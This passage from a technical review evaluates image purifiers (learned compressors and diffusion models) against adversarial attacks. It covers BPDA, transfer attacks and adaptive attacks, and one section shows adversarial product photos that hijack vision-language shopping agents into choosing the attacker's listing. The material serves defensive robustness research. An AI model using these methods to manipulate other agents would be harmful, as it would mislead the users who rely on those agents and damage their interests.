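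The U-Net learned to reproduce the compressor's output by minimising the average absolute difference in pixel values. It trained for 20 epochs and saw each batch of images four times per epoch, three of them with added noise, so that it also learned how the compressor treats disturbed images. The method needs only the compressor's inputs and outputs, so Räber and colleagues class it as grey-box, meaning here that the attacker can run the defence but not differentiate through it. However, a U-Net that matches the compressor's output may not match its slope, as the two-pixel example shows.

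The table gives accuracy with ResNet-50 at a budget of 4/255. White-box PGD ran for ten steps and, according to the paper's list of settings, U-Net BPDA ran for 100.

| Compressor | Clean images | Oblivious | White-box PGD | Identity BPDA | U-Net BPDA | Distortion attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% | 59.2% |
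| ELIC | 60.0% | 58.8% | 16.4% | 40.0% | 18.0% | 54.5% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% | 68.7% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% | 41.3% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% | 55.7% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8% | 51.0% | 26.7% | – | – | – |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1% | 59.3% | 39.0% | – | – | – |

Hyperprior clearly has an obfuscated gradient. White-box PGD did not reduce its accuracy, although even the oblivious attack reduced it by 30 points. When Räber and colleagues replaced its gradient with random numbers, 400 steps of PGD gave almost the same result. A zero gradient from rounding would explain this. Using the U-Net avoided the problem and reduced accuracy to 1.0%.

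The paper presents Hyperprior and HiFiC as a low-realism and high-realism pair, and HiFiC looks much more robust. But the classifier is far more accurate on clean images compressed with Hyperprior than with HiFiC, which suggests that Hyperprior removes less from each image. CRDR and MRIC give a fairer comparison. With both, accuracy under attack rose steadily as realism increased.

### What more steps revealed

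Räber and colleagues repeated the white-box attack on CRDR with up to 400 steps on 5,000 images. The table also shows the U-Net results for comparison.

| CRDR setting | Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low realism | White-box PGD, 10 steps | 16.2% | 8.6% | 3.8% |
| Low realism | White-box PGD, 100 steps | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Low realism | White-box PGD, 400 steps | 7.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
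| Low realism | U-Net BPDA, 100 steps | 29.0% | 12.1% | 3.0% |
| High realism | White-box PGD, 10 steps | 36.1% | 24.4% | 13.9% |
| High realism | White-box PGD, 100 steps | 20.8% | 8.9% | 2.5% |
| High realism | White-box PGD, 400 steps | 19.2% | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| High realism | U-Net BPDA, 100 steps | 47.6% | 26.6% | 8.0% |

The paper's main comparison of realistic and less realistic compressors relies mostly on ten-step attacks, which overstate the advantage of the realistic ones. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the gap between the two CRDR settings was about 16 points after ten steps and five after 400. At 4/255, it shrank from 20 points to about 12.

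Part of the remaining difference comes from accuracy on clean images, which was 62.0% with high realism and 46.1% with low. At 4/255, the high-realism setting kept 31% of its clean accuracy and the low-realism setting kept 17%. So realism still seems to help, but this doesn't show how. The classifier never trained on CRDR's plainer images, so it may be less sure of its answers on them and easier to push into an error. Retraining it on each setting's output would test that.

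The protection is modest in any case. *Keep It Real* lists 33.2% accuracy under attack at 4/255 for an adversarially trained classifier from 2019 with no compressor, though the figure comes from another paper's tests. Räber and colleagues also put realistic CRDR in front of eleven of the most robust ImageNet classifiers available, and it lowered every classifier's accuracy under attack by four to six points at 4/255.

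### Are bad gradients responsible?

Räber and colleagues argue against obfuscation partly on the grounds that the 400-step attack almost completely defeats CRDR at 16/255. They reason that the budget only changes the size of the region the attack searches, so any accuracy that survives at smaller budgets must be genuine. This doesn't follow, because an attack can succeed in a large region and still miss many of the rarer adversarial examples in a small one. Ten steps left low-realism CRDR with under 4% accuracy at 16/255 but 16.2% at 4/255, where 400 steps left half as much.

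The paper also plots how the loss changes around an attacked image. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.33 with low realism, 0.32 with high realism and 0.05 for the classifier alone. This is some evidence that realism does not make the loss surface rougher. However, both surfaces are about six times as rough as the classifier's, and the paper acknowledges that CRDR may obscure its gradients to some degree.

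The comparison with the U-Net supports their view more strongly than they realised. At 16/255, U-Net BPDA reduced realistic CRDR's accuracy to 8.0% and white-box PGD reduced it to 13.9%, so they suspected that the true gradient becomes less useful at large budgets. But the U-Net attack had ten times as many steps. When both attacks had 100 steps, white-box PGD reduced accuracy to 2.5% and was also far stronger at the smaller budgets, so CRDR's own gradient is clearly informative.

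The results of the adaptive realism attack suggest that high realism may make the gradient slightly worse after all. A defence's own gradient should work best, but against realistic CRDR at 8/255, the best gradient came from a less realistic setting of the same network. It left 21.2% accuracy, compared with 24.3% for the defence's own gradient. With a vision transformer as the classifier, the figures were 13.9% and 17.0%. Against low-realism CRDR, the defence's own gradient worked best by a wide margin. The difference for realistic CRDR is only about three points, and these attacks had only ten steps.

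### What a stronger attack would need

Increasing the attack from 200 to 400 steps lowered realistic CRDR's accuracy at 4/255 by less than one percentage point, so running the same attack for longer would probably have little effect, though a different attack might lower accuracy further. According to the paper's listed settings, each PGD step was a quarter of the budget, regardless of the number of steps.

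Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Control Your View*, give a reason to shrink the step size during an attack. They tried to make a compressor output a completely different picture of the attacker's choice, and PGD with a fixed step size failed. They argue that a compressor returns roughly what it receives for most inputs, but greatly amplifies small changes in a few narrow regions. Large steps help an attack find such a region but then carry it back out. The attack succeeded when they halved the step size four times during the run, at budgets of 0.06 to 0.10 and with 500 to 40,000 steps. Causing a misclassification is much easier than choosing the whole picture, so shrinking the step size might make less difference when attacking a classifier.

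A stronger test of CRDR could combine a shrinking step size with the borrowed gradients and run for hundreds of iterations. It would have to bring the realistic setting close to the other setting's 7.7% at 4/255 to show that realism mainly hinders the attack's search. If several quite different attacks all stopped near 19%, the case for a real effect would be much stronger.

Most other recent work on learned compressors has different targets. The attacks that Lu and colleagues review are mainly meant to degrade the image or inflate the file, and only some involve a network that uses the compressor's output. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) does include such networks. It criticises the evaluation of an earlier defence, which refines at test time, for leaving the refinement step out of the attack. It considers attackers who know the whole defended system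 and either use BPDA or differentiate through the unrolled refinement.

### The cost of testing diffusion

Compressors based on diffusion models produce the most realistic images, so they would be the best test of the realism theory. Räber and colleagues left them out because of the computation required, but did try a small-scale attack on the diffusion purifier that Lee and Kim proposed after breaking DiffPure. Purifying 100 images with it takes over an hour on an RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR.

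The U-Net attack failed, probably because the U-Net could not reproduce the purifier's random variation. At 8/255, accuracy was 69% on 100 attacked images and 68% on clean ones. This attempt alone used about 2,000 GPU hours.

They then ran 100 steps of PGD with averaged gradients on a weaker version of the purifier with only nine diffusion steps, few enough to differentiate through directly. On 64 images that the system initially classified correctly, accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the attack. After adjusting for errors on clean images, this is about 20%, compared with 8.9% for realistic CRDR after the same number of steps. With so few images, the margin of error is about eight points either way.

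The 64 images took two days on two A100 graphics cards, or 16 images per card per day. At that rate, one card would need ten months for the 5,000 images used for the long CRDR attacks, and more than eight years for the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000.

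## Attackers who do not have the exact defence

A company that protects a classifier with a purifier can keep the purifier secret. Secrecy did not protect MagNet, which Carlini and Wagner defeated by attacking autoencoders they had trained themselves. It may help a diffusion purifier even less, because most of these defences reuse an existing diffusion model, so an attacker can build a similar purifier without any training.

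### Attacking one purifier through another

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attack on one purifier also works on others. Under its "transfer-only" rules, the attacker can differentiate through one complete system, the surrogate, but can't see the target's parameters or gradients, query the target, or combine several surrogates. Every system has the form f(g(x)), with the same ordinary ResNet-50 as the classifier f, so only the purifier g changes. The main tests limit the perturbation to 4/255, because a larger one can cause errors by damaging the picture, and these would look like transfer.

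The surrogate is a diffusion purifier that removes its noise in three steps, few enough to differentiate through directly. The attack runs PGD with EOT for 40 steps of 1/255, averaging the loss at each step over five random runs of the surrogate. It takes about 2.3 minutes per image and keeps the version with the highest loss, which the attacker then submits to a system with a different purifier.

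The table shows how often each attack caused a misclassification on 500 ImageNet-style images. The columns differ in what the attacker differentiated through.

| Target | Classifier only (oblivious) | Mean filter | Gaussian noise and blur | Diffusion surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 100% | 51.4% | 72.4% | 87.6% |
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 100% | 99.8% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 32.8% | 100% | 100% | 96.2% |
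| JPEG, quality 20 | 19.4% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 7.4% | 7.8% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 44.4% | 54.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 8.8% | 7.8% | 58.0% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 6.0% | 9.8% | 10.6% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 13.2% | 16.2% | 91.2% |

The last column averages 80.4%, the paper's headline figure, which includes the row with no purifier. The eight purifiers alone average 79.5%, and the five based on diffusion average 72.6%. The attack may not have caused some of these failures. Wang and colleagues say they used only images that every system classified correctly, but they also report that the purifiers' accuracy on clean images ranged from 87.0% to 97.8%. If those figures come from the same images, the purifiers' ordinary errors account for about seven points of the average.

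In another test, the attack had to make the classifier return a chosen wrong class, which random damage to the picture rarely does. It succeeded 82.3% of the time on average at a budget of 16/255, so damage is not the main explanation.

Simple filters were poor surrogates for diffusion purifiers. An attack computed through the mean filter fooled four of the five diffusion purifiers at most 13.2% of the time, while the diffusion surrogate's images fooled the mean filter 94.2% of the time. A mean filter lets through many changes that a diffusion purifier would remove, so an attack computed through the filter can rely on them. An attacker who doesn't know which purifier is in use should therefore assume a strong one.

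The surrogate used a noise level of 150 time steps, the same as DiffPure, ContrastDiff, SSNI and Divide-and-Conquer in these tests, so it was closer to those targets than the word "transfer" suggests. Against DiffPure, the attack is much like the one by Lee and Kim, who knew the defence and shortened it to get a gradient. Wang and colleagues found that using more than two denoising steps made little difference, but averaging five runs instead of one raised the success rate against DiffPure from 49.0% to 63.6%. A test with mismatched noise levels would show whether a defender gains anything by keeping the noise level secret.

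The attacker also had the exact classifier. Wang and colleagues reply that sharing a classifier doesn't guarantee transfer, since attacks through simple filters mostly failed against diffusion purifiers. This shows that the choice of surrogate purifier matters, but not that the attack would work on an unknown classifier. Their own results without purifiers suggest that fooling an unknown classifier would be much harder. At 4/255, PGD on ResNet-50 fooled three classifiers with other architectures only 2.8% of the time on average, and the best specialised transfer attack reached 14.3%. Hiding the classifier may therefore protect a system more than hiding the purifier.

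### What the sensitivity maps measure

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to a shared weakness, in that different purifiers leave the same parts of an image open to attack. Many purifiers have no convenient gradient to compare, so the researchers disturb the input at random and record how the output responds. For each image, they do the following:

1. They purify the image ten times and average the results.
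2. They move every pixel value up or down by 16/255 at random, purify the new image ten times, and average again. They repeat this with five random patterns.
3. They label each pixel value 0 if its output never moved by more than 2/255. They label it −1 if the output always moved further than that in one direction, although the disturbances went both ways. Every other pixel value gets +1, for "sensitive".

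The similarity of two maps a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), averaged over 100 images. It was positive for every pair of purifiers.

A positive similarity is weak evidence of a shared weakness. In the two-pixel example, the averaging purifier responds to both pixels, so its map would almost certainly be (+1, +1). The bare classifier has the same map, so the similarity is 1, the maximum. Yet the best attack on the bare classifier fails completely against the averaging purifier, because the map doesn't show which pixels have to move together. Maps can also agree by chance. If two purifiers each independently leave a random 80% of pixel values sensitive and the rest at 0, their expected similarity is about 0.8.

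The cosine also cannot explain why transfer works better in one direction, since it is the same both ways. To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues count the pixels each map marks as sensitive, and they recommend a surrogate with few sensitive pixels. The attack results support the claim that one purifier can stand in for another much better than the maps do.

### Purifiers for a shopping agent

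Purifiers might also protect AI agents that use websites. Such an agent gives a screenshot of the page to a vision-language model, which processes both images and text and chooses what to click. A seller who uploads a product photo controls part of that screenshot.

In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) made agents select the attacker's listing 91.9% of the time at a budget of 16/255. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut this only to 75.2%, and accuracy on clean tasks fell to 89.3%. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) used a different attack, with a budget of 8/255, that draws the model's attention to one photo. The same JPEG setting cut its success on one model from 93.3% to 21.6%, but optimising the attack through JPEG raised it to 53.3%. Seip and Hein did not test diffusion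 purifiers, which they expected to be too slow for an agent.

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues ran their tests with a protocol called AgenticPure, on an agent that uses the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent sees a 960-by-540-pixel shop page with five products and has to pick the one the user asked for. The attacker changes the photo of one wrong product to make the agent choose it. The budget is 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range, so people can see the change. But two annotators identified the altered products at least as accurately as the clean ones.

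The study covers three published diffusion purifiers:

- Divide-and-Conquer, by Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, adds more noise to the regions where the classifier's internal activations are strongest and less elsewhere. It fills in the noisier regions first, then denoises the whole image.
- SSNI, from *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), picks a noise level for each image. The further the image seems to be from clean data, judging by the size of its score, the more noise it adds.
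- DiffCAP, from *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025), adds noise gradually until a rule based on the similarity of the model's image representations tells it to stop, then denoises.

Lin and colleagues ran these on overlapping tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, so the page kept its original resolution. For most tests, they shortened Divide-and-Conquer from 200 network runs to four, a version called DC-4. This cut the time per purification from 46 seconds to about one. The agent averaged the results of four purifications, so the total delay was about four seconds instead of about three minutes.

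### An attacker who ignores the purifier

The grey-box attacker in this study knows the agent's model and task but not the defence, and computes every attack on the undefended agent. The attack is therefore oblivious, though well prepared. For each page, Lin and colleagues made five images with smooth, low-frequency changes and three "web-hardened" images, which they optimised to survive the kind of random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur that a photo might encounter on a real website. They scored each defence on the image that worked best against it.

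They also compared DC-4, which lost 3.0 percentage points of accuracy on unattacked pages, with settings of JPEG compression, added noise and reduced colour depth that lost no more than that. Against the web-hardened images, DC-4 kept 85.0% accuracy on 60 pages (95% interval 76.7 to 92.5), while the best simple transformation kept 40.0% (28.3 to 51.7).

The simple transformations had barely helped. With no defence, the hardened images made the agent choose the attacker's product on 37 of the 60 pages, so its accuracy was at most 38.3%. DC-4 also did better on 273 new pages, where accuracy against all eight images was 83.2%, compared with at most 44.0% for the simple transformations. With a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy against the hardened images was 78.3% with DC-4 and 28.3% with the simple transformations.

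This comparison favours diffusion, however. The attacker had prepared the images for JPEG, noise and blur, but not for any diffusion purifier.

The mask that marks the important regions, which gives Divide-and-Conquer its name, added little. DC-4 kept 84.2% against all eight images without the mask and 87.5% with it, and the interval for the difference includes zero. SSNI kept 56.7%, while a fixed noise level that lost as much accuracy on clean photos kept 75.0%. SSNI hardly raised its noise level on attacked photos, probably because a smooth change looks like ordinary picture content. This may also be why SSNI was the weakest diffusion purifier against the transfer attack.

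### An attacker who differentiates through it

Lin and colleagues then gave the attacker access to the defence. The adaptive attack starts from a grey-box image and takes 60 more steps on the exact page the agent will see. For diffusion purifiers, it uses checkpointing to compute the exact gradient through every tile and denoising step, and averages two random purifications per step. For JPEG, it uses BPDA. The table gives accuracy with 95% intervals. The grey-box column covers all eight images.

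| Defence | Grey-box | Drop in points | Adaptive | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 87.5% (79.2–94.2) | 30.0 | 57.5% (45.0–70.0) | 60 |
| DC-4 with more noise outside the mask | 89.2% (81.7–95.8) | 8.4 | 80.8% (70.8–90.0) | 60 |
| Diffusion at a fixed noise level of 0.2 | 85.0% (75.0–93.3) | 34.2 | 50.8% (38.3–63.3) | 60 |
| SSNI | 45.0% (25.0–65.0) | 15.0 | 30.0% (10.0–50.0) | 20 |
| DiffCAP | 25.0% (10.0–45.0) | 15.0 | 10.0% (0.0–25.0) | 20 |
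| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% (28.3–51.7) | 31.7 | 8.3% (1.7–16.7) | 60 |
| Gaussian noise, 16/255 | 39.6% (28.3–51.3) | 27.5 | 12.1% (5.0–20.0) | 60 |

DC-4 lost about as many points as JPEG but started much higher, so it was still far ahead. The version with more noise outside the mask lost the least, but it lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points instead of 3.0.

These accuracies under adaptive attack could still be too high. To check whether the attack had finished, Lin and colleagues extended it to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a restart. Accuracy with DC-4 went from 97.5% to 95.0%, a change of −2.5 points (−7.5 to 0.0). With the fixed noise level, it went from 95.0% to 80.0%, a change of −15.0 points (−30.0 to −2.5), so that attack had stopped too early. The small change for DC-4 is weak evidence that its attack had finished, because the check started at 97.5%, far above the 57.5% measured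 on 60 pages, and so probably covered easier pages or only part of the attack. Lin and colleagues did not run this check on the version that kept 80.8%.

A second check varied the budget on ten pages. Accuracy with DC-4 was 70.0% at both 8/255 and 16/255, 75.0% at 24/255 and 30.0% at 128/255. The small rise at 24/255 means little with so few pages. The 30.0% is more suspicious, because an attacker could probably push accuracy lower with a budget of 128/255, which is enough to blend their photo half and half with a picture of the product the user wants.

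### JPEG outside the attacker's range

JPEG's results depended heavily on which compression settings the attacker had prepared for. Lin and colleagues tested this on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, at a budget of 8/255. The hardened attack was optimised against JPEG qualities from 60 to 95. On the resulting images, JPEG kept 60.1% accuracy at quality 30, 66.9% at quality 20 and 76.7% at quality 10. It seemed to be more robust the further its quality setting was from the attacker's range.

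They then added an attack trained on quality settings from 10 to 95. Accuracy fell by 9.8 points (5.0 to 15.1) at quality 20, but by only 0.8 points at quality 50. The new attack still did not target any particular setting, so an attacker who knew the quality could probably have lowered accuracy further.

On the shop pages, JPEG and blur kept 95.0% to 96.7% accuracy against the attack by Seip and Hein at 8/255, but only 28.3% to 31.7% against the web-hardened images at 64/255. A defender who tested only the published attack would have thought JPEG was enough.

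### The cost of resizing

The original Divide-and-Conquer shrinks every image to 256 by 256 pixels, the size its diffusion model expects. On a shop page 960 pixels wide, this reduces a product photo from 176 pixels across to about 47. The drop in performance on clean shop pages rose from 3.0 points to 16.5 (11.3 to 22.0), and robustness did not improve.

On TextVQA, resizing lowered performance by 35.7 points (29.5 to 42.0), while DC-4 on full-resolution tiles lowered it by 4.0 (0.5 to 7.6). Part of this difference comes from how the system combined its random purifications. The 4.0-point drop is for a majority vote over 20 of them, and averaging the scores of four gave a drop of 10.8. Tiling also worked less well with the second model, where resizing lowered performance by 58.8 points and tiling by about 26.5.

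The agent's decision depends on small details. When Lin and colleagues blanked out the photo of the requested product, the agent's accuracy fell to 21.0%, about the level of guessing. Purifying only the product photos lowered accuracy as much as purifying the whole page, so a defender can't reduce the loss by leaving the rest of the page unpurified.

### One purifier, two kinds of outsider

Divide-and-Conquer looks strong in one study and weak in the other, mainly because the two attackers know different things about the defence. Lin and colleagues' grey-box attacker does not know that there is a diffusion purifier. Wang and colleagues' attacker does not have the exact purifier but expects one and practises on a substitute. In their tests, this practice raised the success rate against Divide-and-Conquer from 6.0% to 69.6%.

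At a budget of 8/255, the substitute attack succeeded 98.2% of the time, although Pei and colleagues had reported 60.06% accuracy at that budget with the same type of classifier. The two results are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues ran the defence at half its usual ImageNet noise levels. But the original ImageNet test used only 20 attack steps.

To connect the two studies, the shopping test could include photos optimised through a public diffusion purifier. DC-4's accuracy on them would probably be between the 85.0% it kept against an attacker who ignored it and the 57.5% it kept against one who had a copy. If it were close to 57.5%, keeping DC-4 secret would do little to protect the shop or its customers.

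## Purifiers trained or redesigned to withstand end-to-end attacks

If secrecy protects a purifier only partly, the defender needs one that still works when the attacker has a copy. One approach is to train the purifier on the attacks it will face. This method, adversarial training, comes from work on classifiers, and adversarially trained classifiers are the standard a purifier has to beat.

### Adversarial training as a minimax problem

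Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for classifier weights θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

The inner maximum is the worst change δ within the budget for one training image, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the images changed this way. PGD approximates the inner maximum and has to run again for every batch because the weights keep changing, so ten-step PGD adds about ten forward and backward passes to each update.

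Classifiers trained this way have improved since 2018, when Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues list 65.9% for a WRN-70-16 from 2020 and 70.7% for one from 2023, both under AutoAttack at 8/255. The 2023 classifier, which also gets 93.3% of clean images right, benefited from training on about 50 million additional images generated by a diffusion model.

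However, the protection is narrow. The 2023 classifier was trained only on l-infinity attacks, and its accuracy is 29.0% against changes with a Euclidean (l2) norm of up to 1 and 8.5% against changes with a total absolute size (l1 norm) of up to 12.

To train a purifier g with weights φ in front of a fixed classifier f, the same problem becomes

min_φ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L( f(g_φ(x + δ)), y ) ]

The inner attack now needs the end-to-end gradient, and only the purifier changes.

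### Denoisers that weaken a robust classifier

The attacks used to train the 2017 denoisers targeted only the classifier. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021), Zhou, Wang and colleagues found that such denoisers can do harm. They put three such denoisers in front of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and ran 40 steps of PGD through both networks on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. NRP is a denoiser from 2020.

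| In front of the classifier | Clean images | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.4% | 43.3% |
| APE-GAN's generator | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| NRP | 82.4% | 13.7% |
| Guided denoiser | 82.6% | 7.9% |
| Jointly trained denoiser | 83.7% | 41.7% |
| Jointly trained denoiser, second version | 82.5% | 43.9% |

A robust classifier tolerates changes up to a certain size, but a denoiser can enlarge a change before it reaches the classifier. Suppose a two-pixel classifier computes a + b − 0.75, which gives 0.25 when both pixels are 0.5. Changing each pixel by 0.1 can lower the score only to 0.05, so it stays positive and the classification doesn't change. A denoiser that doubles each pixel's distance from 0.5 leaves the clean image unchanged, but the same attack then lowers the score to −0.15. Zhou and colleagues found that the average l1 distance from the clean image rose from 7.5 before denoising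 to 18.7 after it.

Retraining APE-GAN's generator and the guided denoiser on end-to-end attacks reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Zhou and colleagues therefore also changed the loss. Their training attack searches for the image that most disturbs the classifier's internal values, without using the label, so that the denoiser does not overfit to one kind of attack. The denoiser minimises a classification loss on the attacked image, a penalty for disturbed internal values and the pixel distance to the clean image. In the second version, they trained the classifier along with the denoiser, then transferred the denoiser to the classifier in the table.

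Joint training recovered almost all of the lost robustness, but a denoiser that returned its input unchanged would have scored 43.3%. Another robust classifier had 43.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with the jointly trained denoiser and 44.1% without it. The networks are smooth and deterministic, so ordinary backpropagation gives exact gradients and one run per image is enough. These results are good evidence that joint training makes a denoiser harmless, but not that such a denoiser adds protection to a robust classifier.

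### ADBM and the bridge to clean images

A purifier has more to contribute when the classifier has no robustness of its own, as with DiffPure. DiffPure's diffusion model trained on clean images with Gaussian noise added, whereas at test time its input also contains an attack. ADBM, by Li and colleagues, fine-tunes the model on images that contain both. If a is the attacker's change, n is Gaussian noise and α_t falls from 1 as noise is added, the training image at noise time t is

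x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · n + w_t · a

w_t = α_T (1 − α_t) / ( √α_t (1 − α_T) )

Purification starts at time T, where w_T = √α_T, so the full attack is present, scaled by the same factor as the picture. At time 0, the weight is zero and the image is clean. The network learns to predict n + w_t · a / √(1 − α_t), which is, up to scale, everything in x_t except the picture. Removing this prediction step by step leads from the noisy attacked image to the clean one, a path Li and colleagues call a bridge.

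They compute each training attack with three PGD steps through a fixed classifier and a one-step estimate of the clean image. They keep the noise and the noise time fixed during those steps, which avoids averaging over random draws. Dropping the classifier, or letting either the noise or the time vary, lowered robust accuracy by about four points. Fine-tuning took about a tenth as many steps as the original training.

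Li and colleagues tested ADBM with exact gradients and 200 steps of PGD, averaging 20 purifications at each step. The same attack had reduced the original 100-step DiffPure to about 46% accuracy. ADBM uses only five denoising steps, so exact gradients take much less computation. Its accuracy was 91.9% on clean images and 47.7% under attack, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. DiffPure with the same five steps had 92.5% and 42.2%. ADBM's training therefore raised accuracy under attack by about five points, but ADBM was still 23 points below the 2023 classifier at the perturbation budget both were trained for.

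ADBM does better than the classifier against attacks that neither was trained to resist. Its accuracy was 63.3% against Euclidean changes of up to 1 and 49.6% under the l1 attack, compared with 29.0% and 8.5% for the classifier. Ordinary DiffPure reached 60.8% and 44.3%, so most of this advantage comes from diffusion purification in general.

Li and colleagues also prove that a one-step purifier's expected squared error is at most a constant times δ if the training loss is at most δ. The proof requires the loss to be small on the specific attacked image. A white-box attacker looks for images with a large loss, so a low average loss during training guarantees little.

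Under black-box attacks on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), ADBM's accuracy was 92.9% to 93.5%, almost the same as its 93.5% on clean images. One of these attacks, Square Attack, tries random changes to an image and keeps those that help. It reduced the accuracy of the best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison to 67.2%. It may be less effective against ADBM because ADBM's answers vary randomly, so a change can appear to help by chance. An attack that repeated each query and averaged the answers would be a stronger test.

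### Training on attacks shaped like noise

Liu and colleagues developed a similar method, adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT), to make the diffusion model itself remove more of the attack. Their tests with known random numbers had suggested that DiffPure relies heavily on hidden noise.

Diffusion models expect Gaussian noise, and an attack does not look like that. ADDT therefore keeps only the order of the attack's values. It draws as many Gaussian numbers as the attack has values and puts the smallest where the attack is smallest, the next smallest where it is next smallest, and so on. If the attack is (0.1, −0.3, 0.2) and the draws are −1.2, 0.5 and 1.1, the result is (0.5, −1.2, 1.1). Writing r(δ) for this result, the training image is

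x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · [ √(1 − λ_t²) · n + λ_t · r(δ) ]

ADDT refines the adversarial perturbation δ in five steps to raise a fixed classifier's loss on the recovered image, then updates the diffusion model, which has to recover the original image x. The perturbation's weight in the noise, λ_t, never exceeds 0.3, so the attack supplies at most 9% of the noise's variance.

With a WRN-28-10 classifier and 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure with ADDT had 89.9% accuracy on clean images. Under 200 steps of PGD with 20 averaged draws, its accuracy at 8/255 was 55.8%, against 48.9% for ordinary DiffPure. The ordinary DiffPure figure is close to results obtained with exact gradients, so the attack's gradients were probably sound. Extra training on clean images alone did not help a related purifier, which suggests that the gain came from the attacks used in training. ADDT also raised accuracy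 when the attacker knew all the random numbers, so the gain does not come only from hiding the best attack direction.

Most of the gap between ADDT's 55.8% and ADBM's 47.7% existed before the additional training. Their DiffPure baselines, which differed in classifier and denoising schedule, scored 48.9% and 42.2%, so ADDT added about seven points and ADBM between five and six. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy under the same attack was 35.8% with ADDT and 35.3% without it, a difference too small to be meaningful with 1,024 images.

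### NADD and a larger amount of noise

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, changed the purification procedure instead of training on attacks. On CIFAR-10, they add noise with a standard deviation of 16, nearly 50 times DiffPure's level relative to the picture. That much noise would normally erase the object, so each early denoising step also pulls the image back towards a target x̄ near the input:

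next image = (1 − w) · (result of the ordinary denoising step) + w · x̄

The target is the input plus a random offset with a length between 0.75 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues call the region of possible targets a ring, and intend it to be close enough to the input to preserve the object but far enough to avoid rebuilding the attack. The pull toward the target stops once the noise level falls to 0.585. After that, each step only denoises and adds a little fresh noise.

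The published settings suggest a different explanation for how the defence works. Ignoring a tiny offset, the weight is w = (t/t_max)^0.03. If t_max is 80, as is usual for this kind of diffusion model, w starts at about 0.95 and is still 0.86 when the pull stops. Two such steps would replace more than 99% of the starting noise with something very close to the attacked input. The ring is also too small to escape the attack, since changing every pixel value by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length at least 1.7.

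Most of the cleaning therefore probably happens after the pull stops, when the network denoises the image as if its noise level were 0.585, although the actual level is much lower. Nguyen and colleagues' tests partly fit this. Robust accuracy was close to zero when the pull continued to the end, and stopping it earlier raised robustness to l-infinity attacks and lowered clean accuracy. But they report that more starting noise helped, up to a level of 16, which this explanation would not predict.

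NADD needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, so Nguyen and colleagues could compute full gradients. They used 512 images and seven random seeds, and averaged 20 draws per attack step. The defence purified each image once. With WRN-28-10, accuracy was 90.2% on clean images, 59.5% under 200 steps of PGD and 71.1% under AutoAttack. The near-zero result with an uninterrupted pull gives some reassurance about the gradients, because it shows that the attack could work through the target x̄.

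Nguyen and colleagues say that NADD beats adversarial training under AutoAttack, where they list 63.4% for an adversarially trained WRN-28-10 from 2021. But PGD is a stronger attack than AutoAttack on NADD, as it was on DiffPure, and under PGD the WRN-28-10 scores 66.0% and NADD 59.5%.

The same problem affects NADD's ImageNet record of 44.2% at 4/255. The paper reports this figure under AutoAttack only, and compares it with adversarially trained classifiers from 2021 or earlier, the best of which scored 39.1%. If PGD lowered the ImageNet figure by as much as it did on CIFAR-10, NADD would fall below that classifier. NADD has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 1.1 seconds per ImageNet image compared with 47 for Lee and Kim's purifier.

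### TARO and the missing part of the gradient

TARO, by Wesego and Rooshenas, optimises the image at test time. At each step, it adds a little noise to one copy of the image and more noise to another, then denoises both. The lightly noised copy gives an estimate u_f that keeps fine detail but may keep some of the attack. The other gives a coarser estimate u_c with less of both. TARO combines them into a target,

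target = u_c + γ (u_f − u_c)

and moves the image towards it. With γ = 1.5, the target goes beyond the fine estimate and exaggerates the detail that the coarse one lacks. Robust accuracy was 87.0% at this setting, 73.6% with γ = 0.5 and 55.8% with γ = 3. A version called TARO-3 uses three noise levels instead of two.

In the main CIFAR-10 test at 8/255, TARO-2 had 93.4% accuracy on clean images and 88.3% under attack, and TARO-3 had 93.5% and 88.6%. Taken at face value, these results are far above any other in this comparison, but the attack used only 20 steps of PGD and approximated the gradient of the whole purification loop with that of a single step. The defence also averaged 20 purifications per image.

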